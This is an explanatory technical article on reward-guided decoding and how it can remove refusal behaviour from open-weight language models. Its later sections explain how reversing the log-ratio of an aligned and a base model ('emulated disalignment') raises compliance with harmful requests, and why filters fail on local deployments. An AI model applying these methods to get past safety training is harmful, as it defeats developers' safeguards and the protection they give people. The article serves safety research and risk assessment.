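# Reward-guided decoding and the removal of safety behaviour from open-weight language models

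## What does a person who runs an open model control?

Reward-guided decoding is a way of generating text in which scores from a second model influence the words a language model chooses. It does not change the language model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Researchers developed the method to make models safer and more helpful, but it works with any score, including one that favours answers the developer trained the model not to give. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them.

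*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. Most of the best-known families, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, come with weights only. They are not far behind closed models, which companies offer only through their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared both kinds on one scale and found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 3 million of them, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn review. Running an open-weight model does not always require a data centre. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such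 models. The larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### From logits to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The list of possible tokens is fixed in advance; for the gpt-oss models it has 201,088 entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token on the list. These numbers are called logits, and they can be large or small, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

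$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast I had" and only three tokens exist: "toast" with a logit of 3, "eggs" with 2 and "soup" with 1. The softmax converts these logits into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Ordinary software outside the network then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. The software adds the token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network and repeats the process until the answer ends. This whole loop is called decoding.

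The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer already written, and $\pi$ the model, treated as a probability distribution over answers.

If someone adds 2 to the logit of "soup" just before the draw, the probabilities become 42% for toast, 16% for eggs and 42% for soup. The network computed the same three logits as before. Reward-guided decoding makes broadly this kind of adjustment, using numbers from a reward model.

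How big was that nudge? The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is the average, over many tokens drawn from $P$, of how much likelier each token is under $P$ than under $Q$, measured on a log scale. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the breakfast example, going from the original distribution to the altered one gives 0.39 nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.27, so the measure isn't symmetric. It is zero only when the two distributions match. The divergence adds up token by token over a whole answer, so an average of 0.01 nats per token, hardly visible in any one word, comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

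### What training puts into the weights

The first and most expensive stage of training is pretraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers feeding a network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and making small adjustments to its weights after each mistake. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

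Models learn to refuse during that further training, called post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward it for better ones, and the better answer to a harmful request is usually to decline. OpenAI used this stage to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content, including illicit advice. The part of post-training that teaches refusal is called refusal training, and the resulting model, which the developer releases, is called the aligned model.

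Refusal training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, rather than adding a separate mechanism. After a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal become likely and the tokens that begin an answer become unlikely. How unlikely depends on the model and the request. But the softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the answer the developer wanted to prevent still has some probability, as do many nonsensical outputs.

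Much of post-training relies on a reward model, which reads a text and gives it a number for how well it meets some goal. Its makers usually start from a language model and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the other. In the standard version, the difference between the two scores translates into a probability that the first answer would win:

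$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being judged better. Whoever sorts the pairs decides what "better" means, so the score measures politeness if they sort by politeness and safety if they sort by safety.

The developer then has the language model write answers, scores them and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the developer pursues the score alone, the language model may end up exploiting the reward model's errors. The usual remedy, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the same model before this stage began:

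$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\big]$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how heavily a model is penalised during training for moving away from the reference model, and the developer sets it. Reward-guided decoding involves a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model, but the user chooses the weight.

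### Four places to intervene

Someone who holds a model's weights runs every step of the computation, and can change the prompt, the decoding, the internal activations or the weights. A customer of a closed model sends text and gets text back, perhaps with a choice of a few settings.

A user can word a prompt so that the model answers a request it would otherwise decline, which is known as jailbreaking. This needs no access to the weights, so it also works on closed models. A person who runs the model can also change its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes text. Adding to these numbers or erasing parts of them can suppress refusals. Changing the weights, through further training or direct editing, alters the model permanently.

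In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) list prompts, weights and internal states as the routes by which people remove safeguards from open-weight models. They do not list decoding separately, although users control it just as much. For example, some watermarking schemes identify a model's output by hiding a statistical signal in the choice of tokens, which requires a special decoding algorithm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can disable that algorithm.

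A new prompt changes the network's input, and edits to activations or weights change how it computes. Altered decoding leaves that computation unchanged and changes only how each token is selected from the output. The model file on the user's disk still matches the developer's original byte for byte, so a check for modified weights would not detect the change. Each chosen token becomes part of the network's next input, however, so steering the early tokens also changes the network's later predictions.

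### Why filters do not bind the user

Companies that serve closed models usually add filters to the model's own refusals. A filter is typically a separate program, often a small model, that reads the request or the answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Filters are part of the system. On a company's servers, every request passes through the filter because users have no other route to the model.

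On a user's own machine, the filter runs only if the user's software calls it. Even if a developer ships an excellent filter with the weights, the user can leave it out. Casper and colleagues call removing it "trivial" for anyone with access to the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the problem in nearly the same terms. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it told developers that in some contexts they would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its products.

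Filters are still worth releasing with open models. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on one has good reason to keep the filter on, because it protects the bank from its customers, and Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable for this kind of use. But filters do nothing against a person who is both operator and user.

Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how much control over the model's use they require. Developers can limit what a model is able to do, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. They can also train it to refuse, add filters and monitors, or restrict who gets access. Filters and access rules need a provider between the user and the model. An open release removes that provider, so the only safeguards left are the gaps in the model's knowledge and its learned refusals, which are both in the weights.

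The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but copies already on private disks keep working.

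### Not refusing, answering, and being right

In the case to examine, a user runs an aligned model with its released weights unchanged and no filter, and gives it a harmful request in plain words. The user chooses a reward and samples in a way that favours answers with a high score. Does the model still refuse, as it was trained to?

A person who runs an open model can select each token by hand. Every sequence of tokens has some probability, so they could make any model produce any text this way, but that would prove nothing because they would have supplied the content. The case that matters is when the reward only steers the text and the aligned model supplies the substance. The steering must also be weak enough that the text stays coherent, which is one reason researchers track the KL divergence between the steered output and the original.

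An attempt to remove a model's safety behaviour can succeed in three senses, which people often confuse. The model may stop refusing but reply with a vague lecture, a change of subject or gibberish. It may give a harmful answer that addresses the request and looks helpful. Or it may give a harmful answer that is correct and useful, so that a person who followed it would get further than they could have without it. The difference between the last two hardly matters for requests such as those for abusive or hateful text, which does damage whether or not it is true. It matters a great deal for weapons or cyberattacks, because instructions that don't work mostly waste the attacker's time.

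The direct way to test whether a model both complies with dangerous requests and answers them correctly would be to ask it realistic questions and compare its answers with an expert key. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and note that publishing one could itself be a security risk, so they measure compliance and accuracy separately. They test compliance with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, using a language model to judge whether each response complied or refused. They test accuracy with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but generally benign technical knowledge. They also measure the quality of the model's answers to harmless prompts, to check whether removing the safeguards has damaged it in general.

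They then multiply compliance by accuracy for a rough measure of what they call effective dangerous capabilities. A model that complied with 90% of the harmful requests and got 60% of the test questions right would score 0.54. But each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and complied with every request would still score about 0.25 by guessing. Picking the right option is also easier than writing out a procedure without mistakes.

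Dombrowski and colleagues compute accuracy by checking which of the four answer letters has the highest probability as the model's first token. This is sensible, because a model's tendency to refuse then can't hide what it knows. But it measures the model without steering. Decoding-time attacks, which try to undo refusals by altering decoding alone, interfere with the choice of tokens, so a model that does well on the multiple-choice test may still write a muddled answer when a reward steers its decoding.

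## How does a reward model steer text while it is being written?

Early work on steering tried to make language models less offensive. GPT-2, a common test model, sometimes continued a harmless sentence with abuse. Retraining a large model for every such problem was expensive, so researchers left the weights alone and changed how the software chose tokens. The methods they have developed since then look quite different, but most approximate the same formula. It comes from the trade-off that developers already use in training, between a high reward and a small KL divergence from a reference model.

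### The best possible trade

Suppose a user wants the distribution over answers, $\pi$, that does best on this trade-off for a prompt $x$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before steering. The KL divergence is also an average over answers drawn from $\pi$, so the two terms combine into one:

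$$-\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence too, except that the values in the denominator don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

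The quantity to maximise is now $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best choice is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a shop's chatbot is answering a complaint about a late parcel. Its first word could be "Wait", with a probability of 0.7, "Please", with 0.2, or "Sorry", with 0.1. A reward for courtesy gives these words 0, 1 and 2 points. If $\beta$ is 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and after rescaling the probabilities become about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The average reward rises from 0.4 to 1.02, with a divergence of 0.34 nats from the original probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 71%. With $\beta$ at 5, it is only 14%, close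 to the original 10%. The inverse, $1/\beta$, is the guidance strength, which sets how heavily the reward counts relative to the model's own probabilities.

Multiplying a token's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same as adding $r/\beta$ to its logit, so a decoder can steer a single token by adding this term to each candidate's logit before the softmax. The less likely a continuation is, the more reward it needs to compete. If one continuation is a million times less likely than another, its reward must be about $14\beta$ higher to make the two equally likely.

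### Why the exact answer is out of reach

The chatbot example has three possible outcomes, but for whole answers $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. With a list of 201,088 tokens, as in gpt-oss, the number of possible 100-token answers has 531 digits. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) gives this sum as the reason direct sampling is infeasible.

Rejection sampling avoids computing $Z(x)$. The software draws a complete answer from the unsteered model, accepts it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward any answer could get, and otherwise tries again. Accepted answers follow $\pi^*$ exactly. But if the best possible answer scores 10 points more than a typical one and $\beta$ is 1, the software accepts a typical answer about once in 22,000 tries. The method also requires $r_{\max}$, which nobody knows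 in advance.

Going token by token doesn't remove the difficulty. The exact rule for the next token is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the unsteered model might finish the answer after that token. To estimate it by brute force, the software would have to write many complete answers for every candidate token, at every step. Practical methods either put something cheaper in place of that average or avoid needing it.

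### Write several answers and keep one

Best-of-N avoids scoring unfinished text. The software generates N complete answers in the ordinary way, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. An ordinary reward model is enough because it was trained on finished answers.

How far does this move the model? The standard formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

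which allows 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 nats for 1,000. Many papers treated this as an equality until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With more draws the user gets the good output almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. When every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, the formula is close to the truth as long as N isn't too large. Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen answer beats a fresh draw at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 94% for 16 answers.

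Because of the logarithm, strong steering takes a lot of computation. Doubling N doubles the computation but adds less than 0.7 nats to the bound, so raising the bound to 5 nats takes about 400 answers. The method also can't return an answer that the model never produces. If a suitable answer has probability $s$, the chance that N draws include one is $1-(1-s)^N$. With N = 64, this chance is 47% if $s$ is 1% and 6% if $s$ is 0.1%.

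Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, reached this ceiling when they tried to make a small Llama model safer. They gave it the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, and a classifier labelled 66% of the unsteered answers harmful. Choosing the best of 8 answers lowered this to 49%, and choosing the best of 32 lowered it to 44%. Choosing the best of 64 was no better than choosing the best of 32. A method that scored individual tokens lowered the share of harmful answers to 26%.

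### Score every candidate token

That method was ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search". Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the $k$ likeliest next tokens, append each in turn to the text so far, and have a reward model score each extended text. Every candidate $v$ then gets a combined score:

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v])$$

The first term is the language model's score for the token, and $w$ is the guidance strength. The software picks the highest-scoring token or samples according to the scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses essentially the same rule to describe token-level steering in general, and notes that methods differ mainly in how they obtain the reward.

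On a standard set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, ARGS raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by 19.56%. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the steered answers better or tied in 64.33% of comparisons. Stronger guidance helped up to a point, after which even the average reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a heavy weight on the reward favours tokens that score well immediately but make the rest of the answer worse.

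ARGS can use an off-the-shelf reward model but has to call it $k$ times for every token. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) had already introduced a way to reduce the computation such calls need. Its reward model reads only from left to right, so the software can store earlier calculations and process only the newest token. The reward model can also be very small. With a small GPT-2 as the reward model, steering a larger GPT-2 took 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary decoding, but steering a 65-billion-parameter Llama model added only about 3%. In the paper's tests on toxic language, this method produced text with the lowest average toxicity of all the methods compared, including some that retrained the language model.

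Both methods consider only a shortlist of likely tokens. This helps prevent nonsense, but a token outside the shortlist can't be chosen, however high its reward.

### An unfinished answer is hard to grade

Most reward models learn from pairs of finished answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, calls these outcome reward models. Process reward models, by contrast, score intermediate steps. ARGS uses an outcome reward model to score unfinished sentences.

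The decoding software needs a forecast of the finished answer's reward, but the reward model's training did not prepare it to make one. Suppose a chatbot has written "I would be delighted". The reward model would presumably score this fragment high for courtesy, but the sentence could continue with "to help" or "if you stopped writing to us". The reward model may also give a good answer a low score simply because it is unfinished.

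*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) analysed this mismatch and concluded that ARGS may score partial text wrongly. The mismatch hurts ARGS's results. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) compared ARGS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model's weights on the same kind of preference pairs. ARGS lost 71% of the comparisons and won 24%. In other tests, its answers often turned into gibberish as they got longer.

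One remedy is to train the reward model on fragments. Deng and Raffel's reward model learns to predict a text's final label from every prefix, with more weight on later prefixes. This works well for toxicity, where one word can determine the label. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* applies a similar method to preference pairs, giving each fragment the label of the answer it came from. With unlimited data, the score then reflects how likely a fragment is to lead to a preferred answer. But this likelihood is based on the answers in the training data, and the steered model may complete the fragment differently.

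*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a fragment by its best possible completion. This suits a search for the single best answer, but it overestimates the score the finished text is likely to get. For example, "I would be delighted" gets the score of its best ending, even if the model rarely writes that ending.

### Forecast the final reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate model to make the forecast directly. They define the value $V^*$ of a partial answer as the average final reward if the unsteered model finishes it, and sample the next token $z$ from

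$$\pi(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\; e^{\lambda V^*(x,\, y_{\le t},\, z)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. They prove that this is the best rule for a trade-off applied one token at a time. It is not quite the same as the optimum for whole answers, because it averages the rewards first and takes the exponential afterwards. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 2, and another leads to 0 or 4 with equal chance. At a guidance strength of 1, the exact rule multiplies their probabilities by 7.4 and 27.8. Mudgal and colleagues' rule multiplies both by 7.4, so it gives no credit for a gamble that could pay off.

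A developer can train the forecasting model, or value function, in two ways. In the first, the language model writes complete answers, and every fragment gets the final reward of its answer as a training target. In the second, the target for a fragment is the average forecast over all possible next tokens, so information about endings gradually spreads back to earlier fragments. Both methods require training an extra model and calling it once per token during steering.

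The value functions made mediocre forecasts, picking the better of two finished answers about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Using them to steer text token by token hardly improved helpfulness and harmlessness. Mudgal and colleagues got better results when they used the value function less often, to choose among several short continuations written by the language model. When the reward was the length of the answer, choosing among 6 continuations at each step roughly matched best-of-N with 50 complete answers, but best-of-N remained better for helpfulness and harmlessness.

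The researchers also used a value function on a larger model of the same family without retraining the function, and it still worked about as well as best-of-N. A steering signal built for one model can therefore help steer another.

### Search in segments

Scoring text in segments is a compromise between scoring every token and scoring only the finished answer. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ends a segment where the language model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. This is a natural boundary because the next token is usually easy to predict within a phrase and harder to predict at the start of a new one. An ordinary reward model then scores the text up to that point. If the score is too low for that stage of the answer, the software usually discards the latest segment and draws another.

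Li and colleagues report that rewards at these boundaries agree well with the rewards of finished answers, so no special reward model is needed. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *TreeBoN*. They scored answers longer than 128 tokens a third of the way through and found little correlation with the final score, even at the end of a complete segment. Both findings may be right, since a large part of a short answer is already close to the whole, but relying on early scores for long texts is risky.

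Qiu and colleagues grow a tree of partial answers, cutting the weak branches and extending the strong ones. They score the branches with a different kind of reward, which comes from comparing two language models. Their method won 55% of comparisons against best-of-N while using 6.3% as much computation.

A higher reward did not always make the model much safer. In Li and colleagues' tests, segment search raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.80 to 8.30, but the share of harmful AdvBench requests counted as answered fell only from 100% to 93%. The reward model had learned from general judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a score of that kind evidently did little to make the Llama model refuse.

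Quamar and colleagues tested where in an answer extra sampling helps most. With the same total budget for every method, they compared three schedules: more samples for the first segments, the same number throughout, and more samples for later segments. Sampling more at the start worked best. On a set of harmful questions, Llama 3.1 8B's answers beat those of the unsteered model 89% of the time with this schedule, compared with 75% for best-of-N with 30 answers. The schedule beat best-of-N across eight models and four datasets, except for Pythia-6.9B on school mathematics. The opening of an answer apparently determines much of what follows, even in mathematics.

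All these searches choose among texts that the language model proposes, so, like best-of-N, they depend on luck when good answers are rare. Yuan and colleagues try to avoid this by starting from an ordinary answer and repeatedly adjusting all its logits to raise the reward without making the text too improbable. On AdvBench, this was up to 77.5% better than the next-best method. It requires calculating gradients through both the language model and the reward model many times per answer. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses gradients more sparingly, inserting a few tokens at a small number of positions and generating the rest with ordinary decoding.

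### Rewards that come token by token

Xu and colleagues avoid grading fragments with a whole-answer model by giving the reward model the form of a language model. The reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that this second model, $\pi_r$, assigns to its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward model learns from the usual preference pairs, and at each decoding step the software combines it with the language model:

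$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

One pass through each model scores every token on the list, so no shortlist is needed. This form also does not limit which rewards are possible. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward for whole answers equals some log-probability plus a constant for each prompt, and rescaling removes that constant. However, the theorem applies to whole answers, while the software rescales at every token, so the text it produces only approximates the ideal distribution.

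This closed most of the gap with training. In head-to-head comparisons, GenARM beat ARGS 65% to 26% and came out slightly ahead of DPO, 48% to 45%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could also steer a 70-billion-parameter language model, recovering more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training gave the larger model. Later work has concentrated on handling several goals at once. GenARM needs a separate reward model for each goal, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) combine these reward models into one, and the user sets the balance between the goals while decoding.

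### The difference between two small models

Some of the most economical methods use no separate reward model. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on inoffensive online comments and another on toxic ones. They called these the expert and the anti-expert, and added the difference between their logits to those of the model they wanted to steer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

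A token's score rises if the expert rates it higher than the anti-expert does. The effect of vocabulary common to all online comments largely cancels out, which leaves the contrast between polite and abusive text. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance that at least one of a prompt's continuations was toxic was 52% with plain GPT-2 and 13% with steering. The steered text was somewhat less natural by an automatic measure, but human raters found it equally fluent. The sign of $\alpha$ sets the direction of steering, so in a second experiment Liu and colleagues used one pair of models to make text either more cheerful or more negative.

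The logit difference is a reward in disguise. Solving the formula for the best trade for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect the choice between them. Dropping it leaves the log-ratio reward, the difference between two models' log-probabilities for the same text. Any further-trained model is therefore optimal for some reward, and anyone with the models from before and after that training can compute it.

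Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use this to transfer the effect of training between models of different sizes. They compute the log-ratio from a small base model and its trained version, known as helper models, and add it to the log-probabilities of a large base model. Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small trained model correctly favours places over dates but gets the city wrong. The large base model favours the right city over the wrong one but also gives weight to the year of birth. Combining them produces the right city.

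Generating each token requires one pass through the large model and two through small ones. Across three model families, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small trained model and a large one. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), which uses the same arithmetic, reports that small models with 7 billion parameters closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

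This arithmetic adds numbers token by token, so the models must share a list of tokens. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement. The large model writes several chunks of text, the two helpers score each one, and the software continues from the best ones. Since only text passes between the models, the method also works on a closed model. It raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, using helpers whose own win rate was only about 10%.

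Zhou and colleagues also argue that log-ratio rewards suffer less from the problem of scoring fragments. In theory, the log-ratio of a partial answer is already a forecast, because it measures how much the prospects of a good full answer have improved since the prompt. But the forecast is for text finished by an ideally trained model, and in practice a different, larger model finishes it.

Guidance from a small model can also make results worse than no guidance, as *To Intervene or Not* (2026) found for several of the pairs of models and tasks it tested. Some existing schemes use the small model only where the steered model is uncertain. If the steered model's most likely token is probable enough, the software accepts it without guidance.

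### What steering costs

The table shows how many passes through each kind of model it takes to generate a 128-token answer. The first three rows are Li and colleagues' counts for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the last two follow from the design of the methods.

| Method | Passes through the language model | Passes through scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 answers | 2,560 | 20 |
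| Scoring 40 candidates per token | 128 | 5,120 |
| Segment search with rejection | 833 | 39 |
| Token-by-token reward model | 128 | 128 |
| Difference between two helper models | 128 | 256 |

A pass through a small helper model takes a fraction of the time of a pass through a large one, and a graphics processor can score many candidates at once. This may be why published timings disagree. Li and colleagues found segment search about three times as fast as scoring every candidate token. Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with segment search taking 87 seconds per answer and ARGS, which scores every candidate token, taking under 8. Their own token-by-token reward model was slightly faster than ARGS, even though it was as large as the language model it steered.

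## Why can the same method undo refusal training?

To get the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, a model's probability for each answer is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are normalised. The derivation doesn't restrict the reward $r$, which can favour courtesy, short sentences or compliance with harmful requests. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses the log-ratio of two small models as the reward, to make a larger model reason at length before it answers. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues used a similar difference as a defence in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They lowered the logits of tokens that were more likely under a Llama base model than under its aligned version, and the success rate of one attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Reversing the sign of the adjustment would make those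 tokens more likely.

Refusals may still be hard to overcome despite this neutrality, because an attacker needs a reward that separates answers from refusals and enough guidance strength to outweigh the refusal training. The theoretical argument is that this training itself provides the reward.

### Refusal training as a tilt

*BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, starts from a helpfulness reward $r$ and subtracts a penalty $C$ whenever an answer is unsafe. With $s=1$ for unsafe answers and $s=0$ for safe ones, the optimal model is

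$$\pi_{\mathrm{safe}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot e^{r/\beta} \cdot e^{-Cs/\beta}$$

The penalty multiplies the probability of every unsafe answer by $e^{-C/\beta}$ before rescaling. If $C/\beta$ is 10, unsafe answers become about 22,000 times less likely relative to safe ones. Someone who then decodes with a reward of $C$ for unsafe answers, at the same $\beta$, multiplies their probabilities by $e^{C/\beta}$, which cancels the penalty exactly and leaves a model trained only to be helpful. An infinite penalty would give unsafe answers a probability of zero, which no finite reward could raise, but the model can't reach that point because its softmax never outputs zero.

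Developers rarely publish their rewards and penalties, but the log-ratio of the aligned model to the base model combines the two. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, proposed computing this reward and then minimising it. Start from the base model, use the negative of the log-ratio as the reward, and call the guidance strength $\alpha$. The formula for the best trade gives

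$$\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Apart from the rescaling, the log-probabilities of the three models lie on a straight line. If the base model is at 0 and the aligned model is at 1, the reversed model is at $-\alpha$, so it is further from the aligned model than the base model is. Someone with the base model already has a model without refusal training, so reversal is worthwhile only if it goes beyond that.

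Suppose a model can only answer a harmful request or refuse it. The base model answers with probability 0.6 and the aligned model with probability 0.001. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights are $0.6^2/0.001 = 360$ for answering and $0.4^2/0.999 = 0.16$ for refusing, so the reversed model answers 99.96% of the time. If refusal training had been weaker and the aligned model still answered 10% of the time, the reversed model would answer 95% of the time. Firmer refusals in the aligned model therefore make the reversed model more compliant, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger safety training creates a greater potential for harm.

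### Is the log-ratio really a safety reward?

The method needs the complete next-token probabilities of both models and a shared list of tokens, which open-weight models from the same family usually provide.

The log-ratio reflects everything the training changed, including tone, length and layout. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that a Llama base model most often favoured, compared with an aligned version, on harmful requests. The most frequent were the end-of-text marker, an opening bracket and line breaks. The two models came from slightly different releases, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety. Still, pushing a model towards such tokens changes its formatting as well as its willingness to answer.

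Zhou and colleagues checked whether the log-ratio penalises harmful answers. For harmful questions from a human preference dataset, they scored the preferred answer, the rejected answer and a rejected answer to a different question. In every model family they tested, safe answers tended to score higher than harmful ones. Their published plots cover only the lowest 15% of scores, so they show which answers the reward penalises most but not how often it ranks a pair of answers correctly.

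In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt that second point. They trained ordinary reward models and log-ratio rewards on the same preference data, starting from the same six language models. The log-ratio rewards were usually less accurate than the ordinary reward models when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but about as accurate or better on mathematics and code. Their explanation for the lower accuracy is that training a log-ratio reward raises the probability of particular tokens, so raising the score of one answer can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

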